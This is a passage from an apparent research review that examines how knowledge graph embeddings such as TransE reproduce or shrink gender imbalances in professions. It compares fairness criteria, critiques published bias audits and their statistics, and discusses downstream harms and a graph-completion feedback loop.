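The two studies' numbers conflict less than their conclusions do. Both find some excess of women in female professions with TransE on the original data. They conflict most clearly on male professions, where Bourli's TransE returns too many men and Radstok and colleagues' returns slightly too many women. But even for these professions, Bourli's TransH agrees with Radstok and colleagues at small K.

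Both studies include lists of 100 people, but the lists cover very different parts of the ranking. Wikidata12k has 110 recorded physicists, so a list of 100 could include nearly all of them. Bourli's subgraph has at least 155,000 male football players, so a top 100 can include fewer than one in a thousand of them. Her lists therefore contain only the most extreme scores, where a small difference between men's and women's average scores can greatly change the mix of men and women.

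The graphs also give the models different evidence. Bourli's subgraph has 2.4 million entities and 268 relations, and she selected people whose gender it records. The original Wikidata12k has 12,848 entities and 25 relations but no genders or occupations, so Radstok and colleagues looked up both in Wikidata. They needed the occupations for training but may have used gender only to count the results. If so, their models could learn about gender only through other facts, such as membership of a men's football team. Hall and colleagues' experiments suggest that a weaker gender signal would lead to less amplification.

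The studies may also differ in how they treat known facts. Accuracy tests usually remove the other correct answers already in the graph before ranking the rest. Neither Bourli nor Radstok and colleagues describe doing this in their people queries. If known facts stay in, a model's list of football players may consist largely of people labeled as football players in the training data. The list's gender mix then reflects which of these players best fit the profession's vector, rather than whom the model would newly predict.

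On the balanced Wikidata12k, TransE's top 100 writers include 74 women, but the data used for comparison contain only 59 women writers. At least 15 of the 74 must therefore be new predictions, meaning women whom those data don't list as writers. New predictions are the ones that matter when a model is used to fill gaps in a graph.

TransE is the only model the studies share, and no result on a real graph includes a measure of variation between training runs. Training all three models several times on the same graph, with known facts removed and K set to a fixed fraction of each profession's size, would show how much of the disagreement is real.

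### Shortcuts in skewed benchmarks

A model can exaggerate a skew in its data and still score well on a standard accuracy test. Rossi, Firmani and Merialdo (2021), in *Knowledge Graph Embeddings or Bias Graph Embeddings?*, give an example from FB15k-237. The currency of a film's budget is the US dollar in 1,164 of 1,210 training facts and 146 of 151 test facts. The models they tested ranked the dollar first in all 146 cases and never found the right answer for the other five, which made them 97% accurate.

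Rossi and colleagues looked for three such shortcuts in five benchmarks. The first occurs when a single answer accounts for more than 75% of a relation's training facts. Their example is gender in a graph where most people are men. Gender in Wikidata12k, which they did not test, would qualify, because answering "male" for everyone would be right 87% of the time. The second occurs when most entities share a default answer, such as English among the languages people speak. The third occurs when one relation nearly always accompanies another, as when the creator of a television program is also its producer.

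They then removed the test questions that these shortcuts could answer. In FB15k-237 they removed 9.8% of the questions, and the share that TransE answered correctly at the first attempt fell from 21.7% to 15.3%, so TransE must have got about 80% of the removed questions right. In YAGO3-10, a benchmark in which two relations are almost interchangeable, they removed more than half of the questions, and TransE's score fell from 40.6% to 8.3%.

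Removing the easiest questions makes any test harder, so the fall alone does not prove that the models used the shortcuts. The currency example is better evidence because the models failed on every exception.

Like Radstok and colleagues, Rossi and colleagues blame the data. They point out that a system based on explicit rules was as vulnerable to skewed data as the embedding models were. But all of these systems are designed to rank the most likely answer first, which would favor the most common answer whenever other evidence is weak. The skewed data and this ranking method could both be necessary for the result. Favoring the most common answer also improves benchmark scores, because the test facts have the same skew as the training facts.

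### Effects of graph structure

Adding women to balance a graph also adds their connections, which affect the vectors too. Marey, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Bias Beyond Homophily*, studied such effects in artificial social networks, where the task is to recommend ten new contacts to each person. They varied the relative size of two groups and homophily, the tendency of people to connect within their own group. This produced 1,024 graphs for each of three settings, which they modeled on real networks of political blogs, Facebook friends and scientific co-authors.

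A statistical model based only on the structure of the graph explained more than 90% of the variation in how evenly the recommendations treated the groups. A measure of homophily alone achieved at least 81% of that explanatory power. These figures are high partly because the graphs within each setting differed mainly in two parameters, so almost any outcome that changed smoothly with those parameters would have been predictable.

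In a further test that is more relevant to balancing, Marey and colleagues statistically removed the effect of homophily and found that other features of the graph still mattered. These included whether one group had most of the highly connected people, how mixed people's immediate contacts were, and how easily information could pass between the groups. The effects also appeared in methods designed to be fair.

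If the same holds for knowledge graphs, equal numbers of male and female football players would not guarantee equal treatment in the predictions. The women might still have fewer facts in their records, or connections to different teams and places. In the balanced Wikidata12k, women are the subject of 4.74 triples on average and men of 5.41. But the social networks had only one kind of link, and group membership was a label on each person instead of a triple in the graph. Marey and colleagues also measured fairness between groups, not changes in gender shares. Their results therefore suggest why balancing might fail, but don't show that it failed here.

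## Fairness measures when men and women have different base rates

Treating men and women equally can mean several things, and algorithmic fairness researchers have turned these meanings into criteria that an audit can check. Each criterion requires a particular rate to be the same for both genders. Base rates determine which criteria a model can satisfy at once. Here, the base rate is the profession rate, the proportion of men or of women who hold a given profession.

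### Four criteria

The criteria apply to yes-or-no predictions, such as whether to flag a person as a banker. In link prediction, an auditor can count a person as flagged if "banker" is the model's top answer to the profession query.

| Criterion | What must be equal for men and women |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Selection rate: the proportion of the whole group that the model flags |
| Equal opportunity | Recall: the proportion of the profession's holders that the model flags |
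| Equalised odds | Recall, and also the false positive rate: the proportion of non-holders that the model flags |
| Predictive parity | Precision: the proportion of flagged people who hold the profession |

In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro introduced equal opportunity and equalised odds. *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) explains that they did so because demographic parity rules out even a perfect model when base rates differ. If 10% of men and 1% of women are bankers, a model that flags exactly the bankers violates demographic parity. Equal opportunity is weaker than equalised odds, and it suits cases where failing to flag someone in the profession is worse than wrongly flagging someone outside it.

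Demographic parity is easier to audit because the auditor doesn't need to know anyone's true profession. Equalised odds requires reliable true labels, which *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) notes are not always available. In a knowledge graph, for example, a woman with no banker triple may still be a banker.

### A worked example

Suppose 10% of men and 1% of women hold a particular job. In both groups, a model finds 80% of the holders and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. The table shows the results for 10,000 men and 10,000 women.

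| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Holders | 1,000 | 100 |
| Holders flagged | 800 | 80 |
| Non-holders flagged | 450 | 495 |
| Total flagged | 1,250 | 575 |
| Recall | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 5% |
| Selection rate | 12.5% | 5.75% |
| Precision | 64% | 14% |

The model satisfies equal opportunity and equalised odds but violates demographic parity and predictive parity. Precision is low for women because 99% of them don't hold the job, and the 5% of these women whom the model wrongly predicts to hold it far outnumber the 80 actual holders it identifies.

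Women are 9.1% of the holders but 31.5% of the people the model flags. The model reduces the gender imbalance in the data simply because it makes mistakes. Wrong flags fall almost evenly on men and women, which moves the share of women among those flagged towards their share of the whole population. Similar errors could explain part of the small excess of women that Radstok and colleagues found in their original graphs.

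Raising women's selection rate to 12.5% would achieve demographic parity. But the model would then flag 1,250 women for a job that only 100 women hold, so its precision for women could not exceed 8%.

Missing facts also affect these figures. If 50 of the 495 women counted as wrongly flagged do hold the job, but the graph lacks the triples, the model's true precision for women is 23%, not 14%.

### Why the criteria conflict

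The selection rate combines correct and incorrect flags. For a group with base rate *p*,

selection rate = *p* × recall + (1 − *p*) × false positive rate

Under equalised odds, the gap in selection rates is therefore the gap in base rates multiplied by (recall − false positive rate). In the example, this is 9 points × 0.75, or 6.75 points. The gap in selection rates is zero only if the base rates are equal or the model flags holders at the same rate as non-holders, which would make the model useless.

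The conflict between equalised odds and predictive parity became prominent in a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that the tool wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. Its developer replied that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be correct for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two findings are connected:

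false positive rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − precision) / precision × recall

If precision and recall are the same for two groups but the base rate *p* differs, the false positive rates must differ. In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a tool with equal precision for both groups could not also have equal false positive and false negative rates.

The formula has an exception when a model makes no false positives. Its precision is then 100% and its false positive rate is zero for both men and women, and its recall can also be equal for the two groups, even if it misses many people who hold the profession.

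Chouldechova's result shows that precision, recall and the false positive rate cannot all be equal across genders, but it doesn't rule out equality in any two of them. Schwertmann and colleagues overstate it when they write that it makes predictive parity (equal precision) incompatible with equal opportunity (equal recall). Suppose the model in the example wrongly flags only 45 women instead of 495. Precision is then 64% and recall 80% for both genders, while the false positive rates are 5% for men and 0.45% for women. Women are now 9.1% of the people flagged, which is also their share of the holders. A model with equal precision and equal recall always reproduces the gender share of the holders in the data, because the number of people flagged equals the number of holders times recall divided by precision.

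Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem for models that give probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the men to whom the model gives a probability of 0.3, 30% hold the job, and likewise for women and for every other probability.
- Balance for the positive class: male and female holders have the same average score.
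- Balance for the negative class: male and female non-holders have the same average score.

All three can hold only if the base rates are equal or the model predicts perfectly. To see why, let *h* be the average score of holders and *n* the average score of non-holders, the same for both genders. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate:

*p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *n* = *p*

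This rearranges to (1 − *p*) × *n* = *p* × (1 − *h*). For given values of *h* and *n*, only one base rate satisfies the equation, unless prediction is perfect (*n* is 0 and *h* is 1). Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that coming close to all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The theorem doesn't apply directly to TransE's raw scores, which are not probabilities.

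These conflicts affect even model A, which predicts engineers from their degrees and has no learned association with gender. If it flags everyone with an engineering degree, its recall is 100% and its precision 80% for both genders. But it violates equalised odds because it wrongly flags 4.8% of men who are not engineers and 1.0% of women who are not. It also violates demographic parity because it flags 20% of all men and 5% of all women.

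To raise women's selection rate to 20%, the model would have to use gender, flagging 150 women without degrees but no men without degrees. Violating demographic parity therefore does not prove that a model has learned an association, and enforcing parity can create one. All four criteria are oblivious, so none of them can distinguish model B from the college model.

### Audits of demographic parity

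Keidar and colleagues tested demographic parity with a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. It predicted people's professions from their vectors, choosing among the five most common professions in FB15k-237 and an "other" class. They then added up the absolute differences between men's and women's selection rates across all the classes.

The totals for gender were 0.127 with TransE, 0.177 with ComplEx, 0.182 with RotatE and 0.191 with DistMult. Halving a total gives the smallest proportion of one gender's predictions that would have to change to match the other's, which here is about 6–10%. Nationality had higher totals, from 0.277 to 0.361, and Keidar and colleagues suggest it as a candidate for debiasing.

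Unequal base rates alone could produce all of these results. Keidar and colleagues acknowledge this problem with an example. If every photographer in a graph were Christian, an accurate classifier would have a large demographic parity gap for religion and a random one would have a small gap. Their Wikidata5m results include a real case. The largest totals, between 1.11 and 1.26 out of a possible 2, are for the position someone plays in a team. A goalkeeper's profession is rarely in doubt, so a good classifier should produce a large gap. Comparing each total with the same sum for people's recorded professions would show whether the classifier adds to the gap in the data, but the main results don't include this comparison.

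Schwertmann and colleagues used a model's top answer to the profession query as its prediction, which let them compare very different models. They built a dataset of 3.1 million Wikidata facts about people and kept 5% for testing. The test set had 3,763 occupation facts, but the graph included a gender for only 1,020 of the people in those facts. They treated the eight most common professions as separate classes and grouped the rest as "other".

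The paper's formula for demographic parity compares selection rates, the proportions of men and of women whom the model predicts to be, say, lawyers. Its explanation in words instead describes the gender share, the proportion of predicted lawyers who are men or women.

The published numbers must be gender shares rather than selection rates. Each person gets one of nine labels, so each gender's nine selection rates add up to 1 and average 0.11, whatever the model predicts. The published averages for men are much higher, at 0.66 to 0.79, and the figures for men and women add up to 1 for every model, as gender shares do.

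The table gives the averages over the nine classes. The first column is men's share of the people predicted to hold a profession minus women's share. SimKGC is a predictor based on BERT, a 2018 language model, and reads short descriptions of people and professions. Its extended version uses additional kinds of corrupted triples in training.

| Model | Share gap | Precision, men | Precision, women | Recall, men | Recall, women |
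|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 0.51 | 0.043 | 0.042 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| DistMult | 0.47 | 0.043 | 0.047 | 0.109 | 0.108 |
| RotatE | 0.32 | 0.041 | 0.044 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| SimKGC, basic | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| SimKGC, extended | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.43 |

Schwertmann and colleagues count a larger share gap as more bias. But men are 85% of the people in the test set, and the same gap calculated from their true professions is 0.67. A model that predicted every profession correctly would therefore count as more biased than all five models in the table. The unequal numbers of men and women are enough to explain the gaps, and the models' predictions are on average less male than the data.

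Women's average share was 23% in the extended SimKGC's predictions and, according to the paper, 15% in the data, a difference of 8 points. However, the 23% is an average over nine classes, while the 15% is women's share of all the people. Averaged over the nine classes, women's share in the data is about 17%, so the difference is 6 points. Women's share rose most for screenwriters, from 0% in the data to 20% in the predictions, and for poets, from 25% to 40%.

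### Recall, precision and the language-model comparison

Schwertmann and colleagues conclude that the language-model predictors are more biased than the embeddings, partly because their gaps in precision and recall between men and women are larger. The recall gap is 0.08 for one version of SimKGC and 0.12 for the other, compared with at most 0.04 for the embeddings. In both versions, recall is higher for women than for men.

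Labelling almost everyone "other" would explain the small gaps for the embeddings, and DistMult seems to have done this. A model that labels everyone "other" has a recall of 100% for that class and zero for the remaining eight, so its average recall is 0.111 for both men and women. Its average precision is 0.043 for men and 0.047 for women, because "other" is the correct label for 39% of the men and 42% of the women. DistMult's published precision matches this model's to three decimal places, and its recall is 0.109 for men and 0.108 for women.

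The precision of TransE and RotatE is similar, which suggests that they rarely identified a specific profession either. Their correct answers may also overstate how well they did, because "Other" covers hundreds of rarer professions, and a model that calls a botanist a pianist is scored as correct.

A model that gives everyone the same label treats men and women equally under almost any criterion. Schwertmann and colleagues note that the embeddings combine low bias with "dismal" precision and recall. Their comparison is mainly between models that can recognise common professions and models that can't, though they treat it as a comparison of bias.

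Keidar and colleagues report a second measure, which they call predictive parity and describe as a comparison of precision. But their formula computes recall, the proportion of people in a profession whom the classifier identifies as holding it. If their code follows the formula, they tested equal opportunity instead.

For gender, these gaps were between 0.008 and 0.037, summed over six classes, or an average of less than one percentage point per class. Recall can be equal when base rates differ, as in model A, but a gap is likely if a model uses gender as evidence, because women in a mostly male profession then have lower scores than the men in it. The small gaps could mean that the classifier recognised men and women in each profession about equally well, or that it recognised few people of either gender, as with DistMult.

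### Six lawyers and one footballer

Schwertmann and colleagues used a test set of 1,020 people, only 149 of them women. Of these women, 63 are in the class "other", and the remaining 86 are spread over the eight professions, an average of about 11 per profession.

| Profession | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Politician | 274 | 34 |
| Writer | 58 | 11 |
| Lawyer | 72 | 6 |
| Actor | 34 | 13 |
| Association football player | 31 | 1 |
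| Poet | 21 | 7 |
| Novelist | 19 | 14 |
| Screenwriter | 26 | 0 |

If a model identifies three of the six female lawyers, its recall for them is 50%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 81%. One more correct answer would raise recall by 17 points. There is only one female footballer, so recall for that group can only be 0% or 100%. Recall for female screenwriters is undefined because there are none, though the published averages seem to count it as zero.

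Averaging over professions gives the one female footballer as much weight as all 34 female politicians. If recall in each class is close to the model's average, chance typically moves the overall gap between men and women by about 0.07, and the footballer accounts for more than half of the variance. The gaps of 0.08 and 0.12 for SimKGC are therefore compatible with no real difference. Both versions of SimKGC were also tested on the same women, so the second result adds little independent evidence.

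Small groups cause a further problem when an audit averages absolute gaps. Random errors in either direction then count as bias, so the average is too high. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows that this upward error is largest when some groups are small, and warns that dropping those groups would exclude people who are already marginalised. Suppose a model's true recall were 50% for both men and women in every class of this test set. The expected absolute gap would still be about 17 points for lawyers and 50 points for footballers, and would average about 17 points over the eight classes that include women.

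*Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) describes a correction for audits that summarise group differences by their variance. The auditor subtracts the average sampling variance and replaces any negative result with zero.

Keidar and colleagues add up absolute gaps, so their totals probably have this upward error. Schwertmann and colleagues also define their summary as an average of absolute gaps, but their published figures match the difference between men's average and women's average. That calculation largely avoids the error, but it lets a gap that favors women in one profession cancel a gap that favors men in another.

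### Comparisons between countries

Das and colleagues used none of the four criteria in their study of 13 countries and regions. They measured bias in the data as the difference between men's and women's profession rates. This is the demographic parity gap calculated from recorded professions instead of predicted ones, so it measures only unequal base rates. For the embeddings, they used the one-step measure and rejected demographic parity because it depends heavily on the data, the classifier and the number of professions.

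Unequal base rates can contribute to the associations that the one-step measure detects. They can't by themselves explain why TransE and ComplEx produce different lists of the most gendered professions, since both models were trained on the same graph. Das and colleagues measured the overlap between the lists by dividing the number of professions on both by the number on either. For the 80 most male professions, the overlap was 0.01 in the US and 0.70 in Kenya.

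The number of professions explains most of this contrast. Kenya's data has 100 professions, and two random selections of 80 from 100 would have an overlap of about 0.67. The US has 1,886, so the overlap would be about 0.02. In both countries, the two models' lists of male professions therefore overlap about as much as random lists would. For female professions, the overlap in the US, the UK, France and Germany is roughly twice what chance would produce, so the models seem to share some information there.

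In a later study, Das, Soni and colleagues did use two of the criteria, equal opportunity and equalised odds. They covered 21 countries and regions and four models: TransE, DistMult, CompGCN (a graph neural network) and GeKC (a generative model). The experiment had four steps:

1. For each profession with at least two men and two women, they hid half of the holders' occupation triples, keeping the ratio of men to women.
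2. They trained the embeddings on the remaining graph.
3. They combined the hidden holders with an equal number of people who did not have the profession, and trained a small neural network on 80% of these examples to tell the two groups apart.
4. They tested the network on the other 20% and compared recall and false positive rates for men and women.

The table gives the averages over all professions and places.

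| Model | Recall, men | Recall, women | False positives, men | False positives, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| DistMult | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| CompGCN | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| GeKC | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The gap in recall is nine points for GeKC and zero for CompGCN. Both models learned from the same data, so unequal base rates alone do not determine the gap, though they could contribute to it. The hidden holders have the profession's gender ratio, while the people without the profession have roughly the ratio of the wider population. If a profession is 90% male in a country where 75% of the recorded people are men, 55% of the men in the examples hold the profession and 29% of the women do. Gender then helps predict who holds the profession, and a network that uses it will tend to miss more of the women who do.

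The equal numbers of holders and non-holders also make the predictions look more precise than they would be in practice. If 1% of women hold a profession, TransE's average rates for women imply a precision of 5%.

Das, Soni and colleagues labelled a profession male-biased if recall was higher for men by at least a threshold amount, and female-biased if it was higher for women by at least that amount. If recall was equal, they compared false positive rates. They set the threshold at one standard deviation below the mean difference. This is a low threshold, since about 84% of values in a bell-shaped distribution lie above it. For a parallel analysis of age, they used one standard deviation above the mean, which only about 16% of values in such a distribution exceed.

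Many of the labels must also be based on very few people. Half of the people in a profession have their triples hidden, and a fifth of those are in the test set, so only one woman in ten is tested. A profession with 20 women has two in the test set on average, and with two women, recall can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

Das, Soni and colleagues then counted how many professions in each place had each label and grouped the places by these counts. They report that the groups match the division between the Global North and South, and interpret individual labels as signs of which jobs men and women do in each. Recall can't support that interpretation, because it measures how well a model recognises people who hold a profession, not how many men or women hold it.

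The grouping may reflect how much Wikidata records about each place. The counts grow with the number of professions, and richer countries tend to have more professions recorded. Twelve of the places also appear in the earlier study by Das and colleagues. With CompGCN, the eight with the most professions in that study fall into one group and the four with the fewest into the other. South Korea, New Zealand and Israel are in the same group as Nigeria and Egypt, while Brazil is with the US. The groups from TransE and GeKC follow the number of professions less closely, so this may not fully explain the grouping.

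### Order in a ranking

All the criteria so far treat a prediction as a yes or a no, but link prediction produces a ranking. Mattos, Lina and Silva (2025) argue in *Breaking the Dyadic Barrier* that demographic parity suits rankings poorly because it ignores order. If a list of ten people contains five women, the selection rates are the same whether the women come first or last.

Researchers who study links between people, such as friendships, usually compare links within a group to links across groups. Mattos and colleagues argue that this can hide an imbalance between the groups. In their Facebook network, 42% of the links connect a man and a woman, 44% connect two people of one gender and 14% connect two people of the other. A model could recommend too many links within the first gender and too few within the second, and the usual comparison would not show this because it combines all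 same-gender links.

They propose a measure that compares the mix in the first place, the first two places, the first three and so on with a target mix:

score = Σₖ wₖ × D(mix in the top *k*, target mix) / Σₖ wₖ, where wₖ = 1 / log₂(*k* + 1)

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two mixes are the same and grows as they differ more. The weights decrease as *k* increases, so an imbalance near the top of the list counts most. With natural logarithms and a target of half men and half women, a list of five men followed by five women scores 0.48, and a list of the same ten people alternating between men and women scores 0.16.

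To test how much order matters, Mattos and colleagues kept the number of links of each kind fixed and arranged them in the best and worst possible orders. This changed their measure but not demographic parity. They also built a method that fills each place in the list with the kind of link that brings the mix closest to the target. It had the best fairness score on all six networks they tested, which is expected, since it was designed to minimise the divergence that the score measures.

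None of the six networks is a knowledge graph, and only part of the argument carries over to professions. In a link between a person and a profession, only the person has a gender, so the problem of adding together two kinds of same-gender links doesn't arise. The point about order applies to the people query if someone reads the list from the top. Order matters less if a program adds every prediction above a cut-off to the graph, because each added prediction then has the same effect wherever it ranks.

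A related problem arises when an audit of profession queries scores only the top answer, as Schwertmann and colleagues' audit did. If a model ranks "lawyer" second for male lawyers and fiftieth for female lawyers, recall is zero for both groups, so the audit shows no difference.

Mattos and colleagues use the proportions in the original graph as their target. In Wikidata12k, 1.8% of the physicists are women, so a list with two women in every hundred places would be close to ideal by this measure. The measure can show whether a ranking departs from a base rate, but using it assumes that the base rate is the right target.

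## What happens when biased embeddings are put to use

Whether a learned association harms anyone depends on what people or programs do with a model's predictions. For their 2022 survey, Kraft and Usbeck searched for peer-reviewed work on social bias in knowledge graphs and found 18 papers published since 2010. The survey covers only one application of embeddings, link prediction. Many of the papers gave social harm as a reason for the research, but only one used an established classification of harms.

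### Two kinds of harm

Kraft and Usbeck distinguish allocation harms from representation harms. An allocation harm is an unfair distribution of opportunities or resources, for example when a recruiter's search leaves out a qualified engineer because she is a woman. A representation harm is an insulting or distorted portrayal of a group, or its omission, for example when an online encyclopedia wrongly lists that engineer as an actor.

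Lower accuracy for women is harder to classify. Das, Soni and colleagues treat it as a representation harm, while Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, treat gaps in performance as allocation harms. The type of harm can depend on how the prediction is used, and the table classifies it on that basis. A wrong profession in a public graph misrepresents a woman, but the same error in a recruitment tool can keep her from getting a job.

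| Use | Possible harm | Kind | Evidence of a gender effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a graph | Women's professions are missing or wrong | Representation | Measured on test facts |
| Question answering and search | Answers leave women out | Representation | Inferred from gaps in the graph |
| Film and music recommendation | Women get less useful lists | Allocation | Measured, with small or no gaps |
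| Job recommendation | Women see worse-paid jobs | Allocation | Inferred for graph embeddings |
| Language models with added facts | Stereotypes, or fewer correct facts about women | Representation | Measured in older models |

It is unclear how many deployed systems use graph embeddings in 2026. Researchers still build on them, as ReaLM does with RotatE. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2023) call them a standard way to represent knowledge graphs in *EXTRACT*. But a system can also use a knowledge graph by looking up its triples directly, so the popularity of the graphs is weak evidence of how widely embeddings are used.

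### Completing the graph

Link prediction is itself an application of knowledge graph embeddings, so the audits of recall by Das, Soni and colleagues and by Schwertmann and colleagues measured its gender effects directly, with mixed results.

These audits tested models on facts already in the graph. They did not add predictions to a live graph and count the resulting errors, so the harm to the people described remains an inference. Fisher and colleagues also inferred harm from the vectors when they warned about using embeddings to check new facts.

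In *On Knowledge in AI*, a dissertation on language models and knowledge graphs, Kraft (2025) reports that more bots add content about Germany to Wikidata than about Vietnam, and warns that automation may widen such gaps. This evidence concerns countries rather than gender, and the bots may not use embeddings.

### Question answering and search

*VisKoP* (2023) describes a platform that answers questions by querying a knowledge base drawn from Wikidata. Its developers counted 339,531 women (18.9% of the total) and 1,458,903 men. They warned that the answers could be gender-biased because many women are missing, but they did not test the answers for bias. The effect they describe does not require embeddings, since a query cannot return someone who is not in the graph.

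Researchers have measured accuracy by gender in systems that answer questions from text. *Toward Deconfounding the Influence of Entity Demographics for Question Answering Accuracy* (2021) found no strong evidence that accuracy was skewed for many demographic properties of the people asked about. In one dataset, accuracy was higher for questions about women, partly because more of those questions concerned entertainment. The data supported few conclusions about women scientists. Comparing overall accuracy for men and women can therefore hide a gap within a profession.

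Kraft and her co-authors analyzed the contents of 20 popular benchmarks for question answering and reading comprehension and found that men were overrepresented in several. A system that performs worse on questions about women could still score well on such a benchmark.

### Recommendation

Some recommendation systems combine users, products and facts about the products in one graph. *Post Processing Recommender Systems with Knowledge Graphs for Recency, Popularity, and Diversity* (2022) tested PGPR, which learns to follow paths through the graph from a user to suitable products. The study measured the quality of each user's top ten recommendations on a scale from 0 to 1.

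On MovieLens film data, PGPR averaged 0.33, and its average was 0.034 higher for men than for women, a statistically significant gap. On LastFM music data, the average was only 0.001 higher for women. Men were 72% of MovieLens users and 75% of LastFM users, so their majority alone cannot explain the gap for films.

The study suggests that embeddings may amplify patterns in the training data, but it did not test this. Later steps can also affect the gap between men and women, which grew to 0.048 when the researchers re-ranked the film recommendations to give more varied explanations that mentioned better-known entities. *Knowledge is Power, Understanding is Impact* (Balloccu, Boratto and colleagues, 2023) compared several recommenders, including two based on knowledge graph embeddings, and also found only small gender differences in usefulness.

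These results concern how well a system serves its users and do not show that it links professions with gender. Guo, Xu and colleagues come closer to testing for such a link. They trained embeddings of MovieLens users on film ratings alone, then showed that the vectors revealed users' gender, age and occupation. This is a privacy risk, and a recommender could use the information, but the experiment did not test whether gender changed the recommendations.

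Job recommendation could cause more serious allocation harm. *Closing the Gender Wage Gap* (2022) measures this harm by comparing the wages of the jobs that a system recommends for men's and women's résumés. The study used word embeddings from recruitment texts, but the same comparison would work for a recommender built on graph embeddings.

### Adding facts to language models

Developers can add a graph's facts to a language model during training or supply them when the model answers a question. To test the first approach, Kraft and Eloïse Soulier compared RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, with KEPLER and CoLAKE, two modified versions that incorporate Wikidata.

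Three tests measured stereotypes in the models. SEAT adapts the word embedding test to sentences. CrowS-Pairs measures how often a model rates a stereotyped sentence as more likely than a less stereotyped one. StereoSet makes a similar comparison, but also measures whether the model avoids nonsensical answers. In a fourth test, the models had to complete facts from Wikidata, such as Dante's place of birth.

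| Test | RoBERTa | KEPLER | CoLAKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAT, gender (0 is best) | 0.940 | 0.789 | 0.329 |
| CrowS-Pairs, gender (50 is best) | 60.15 | 59.39 | 54.41 |
| StereoSet, gender (100 is best) | 60.48 | 68.63 | 70.43 |
| Correct facts about women | 12.71% | 13.08% | 13.76% |
| Correct facts about men | 19.36% | 18.81% | 21.01% |

Kraft concludes that adding knowledge does not solve the problem of bias, because the results were inconsistent across tests and social groups. On SEAT, for example, both modified models did worse than RoBERTa for race and religion. Gender was the only category in which both did better than RoBERTa on all three stereotype tests. Some of these improvements are tiny. The CrowS-Pairs percentages are consistent with a set of 261 sentence pairs, in which case KEPLER's gain would be two pairs and CoLAKE's 15. In StereoSet's separate category for professions,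 both models scored slightly worse than RoBERTa.

The gender gap in correct facts remained, at 6.7 percentage points for RoBERTa, 5.7 for KEPLER and 7.3 for CoLAKE. CoLAKE improved for both genders, but more for men. The women and men in the test may differ in profession, period or fame, so gender may not cause the whole gap.

Kraft also describes an earlier experiment in which Melotte and colleagues trained language models on graphs of everyday knowledge, such as what a gentleman is capable of. Models trained on larger graphs were more biased.

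The second approach, retrieval-augmented generation, finds relevant material and gives it to the model with the question. *How Significant Are the Real Performance Gains?* (2025) describes GraphRAG, the version that retrieves from knowledge graphs, as particularly popular, but *When to use Graphs in RAG* (2025) notes that it often performs no better than ordinary retrieval. GraphRAG methods follow links in the graph and pass what they find to the language model, so an association in TransE's vectors need not affect the answer.

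Recent measurements of bias in retrieval mostly concern documents. In *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems* (2026), Parihar and Cheng examined more than 13 types of bias and found that retrieval reduced bias overall, while prompting models to reason step by step increased it. *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (2025) reports that every model showed more gender bias after retrieving stereotyped documents and less after retrieving documents that contradicted stereotypes. The two findings are compatible if Parihar and Cheng's systems retrieved documents that were less stereotyped than the answers the models gave without retrieval.

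Zhang (2026) points out in *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that balanced retrieval does not guarantee balanced answers. Gaps in opposite directions on different topics can also cancel out in an average.

*KG-FairDiff* (2026) does retrieve from a graph, but it does so to reduce bias in image generators by revising their prompts. The graph has about 1,200 hand-picked triples, including occupational stereotypes and statements that contradict them. The paper does not test the effect of retrieving ordinary facts from Wikidata, which could depend on the question. A triple stating that Anna is a chemist gives the model direct evidence about her, but a request for examples of physicists could return mostly men because most physicists in the graph are men.

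### The feedback loop

Predictions could also change the data on which later models train:

1. A model trained on the current graph suggests people for a profession.
2. Editors or software accept some of the suggestions and add them as triples.
3. The new triples change the profession's gender share and the rates at which women and men hold it.
4. The next model trains on the enlarged graph and treats the accepted predictions as recorded facts.

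Suppose a graph records *N* people in a profession, and women's share of them is *s*. Each round adds *M* people, and women's share of the additions is *r* × *s*. The new share is

*s* × (*N* + *rM*) / (*N* + *M*)

The table starts with 800 male and 200 female engineers and adds 500 engineers per round. It shows women's share after each round.

| Model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
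| Exaggerates the male majority (*r* = 0.75) | 20% | 18.3% | 17.2% | 16.3% |
| Reproduces the share (*r* = 1) | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Shrinks the male majority (*r* = 1.25) | 20% | 21.7% | 23.0% | 24.2% |

The loop therefore does not always increase the imbalance. The small excess of women that Radstok and colleagues found on the original data would raise women's share, while the small excess of men in Bourli's TransE lists for male professions would lower it. The changes also shrink in later rounds because each batch is a smaller part of the graph.

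Checking the suggestions would limit the damage. Suppose there are really 2,500 engineers, 500 of them women. After three rounds with *r* = 0.75, the graph has 2,500 engineers, but only 408 of them are women, so it omits at least 92 female engineers and wrongly lists at least 92 men as engineers. If editors accepted only true suggestions, the model could still delay women's inclusion, but women's share would return to 20% once the graph was complete.

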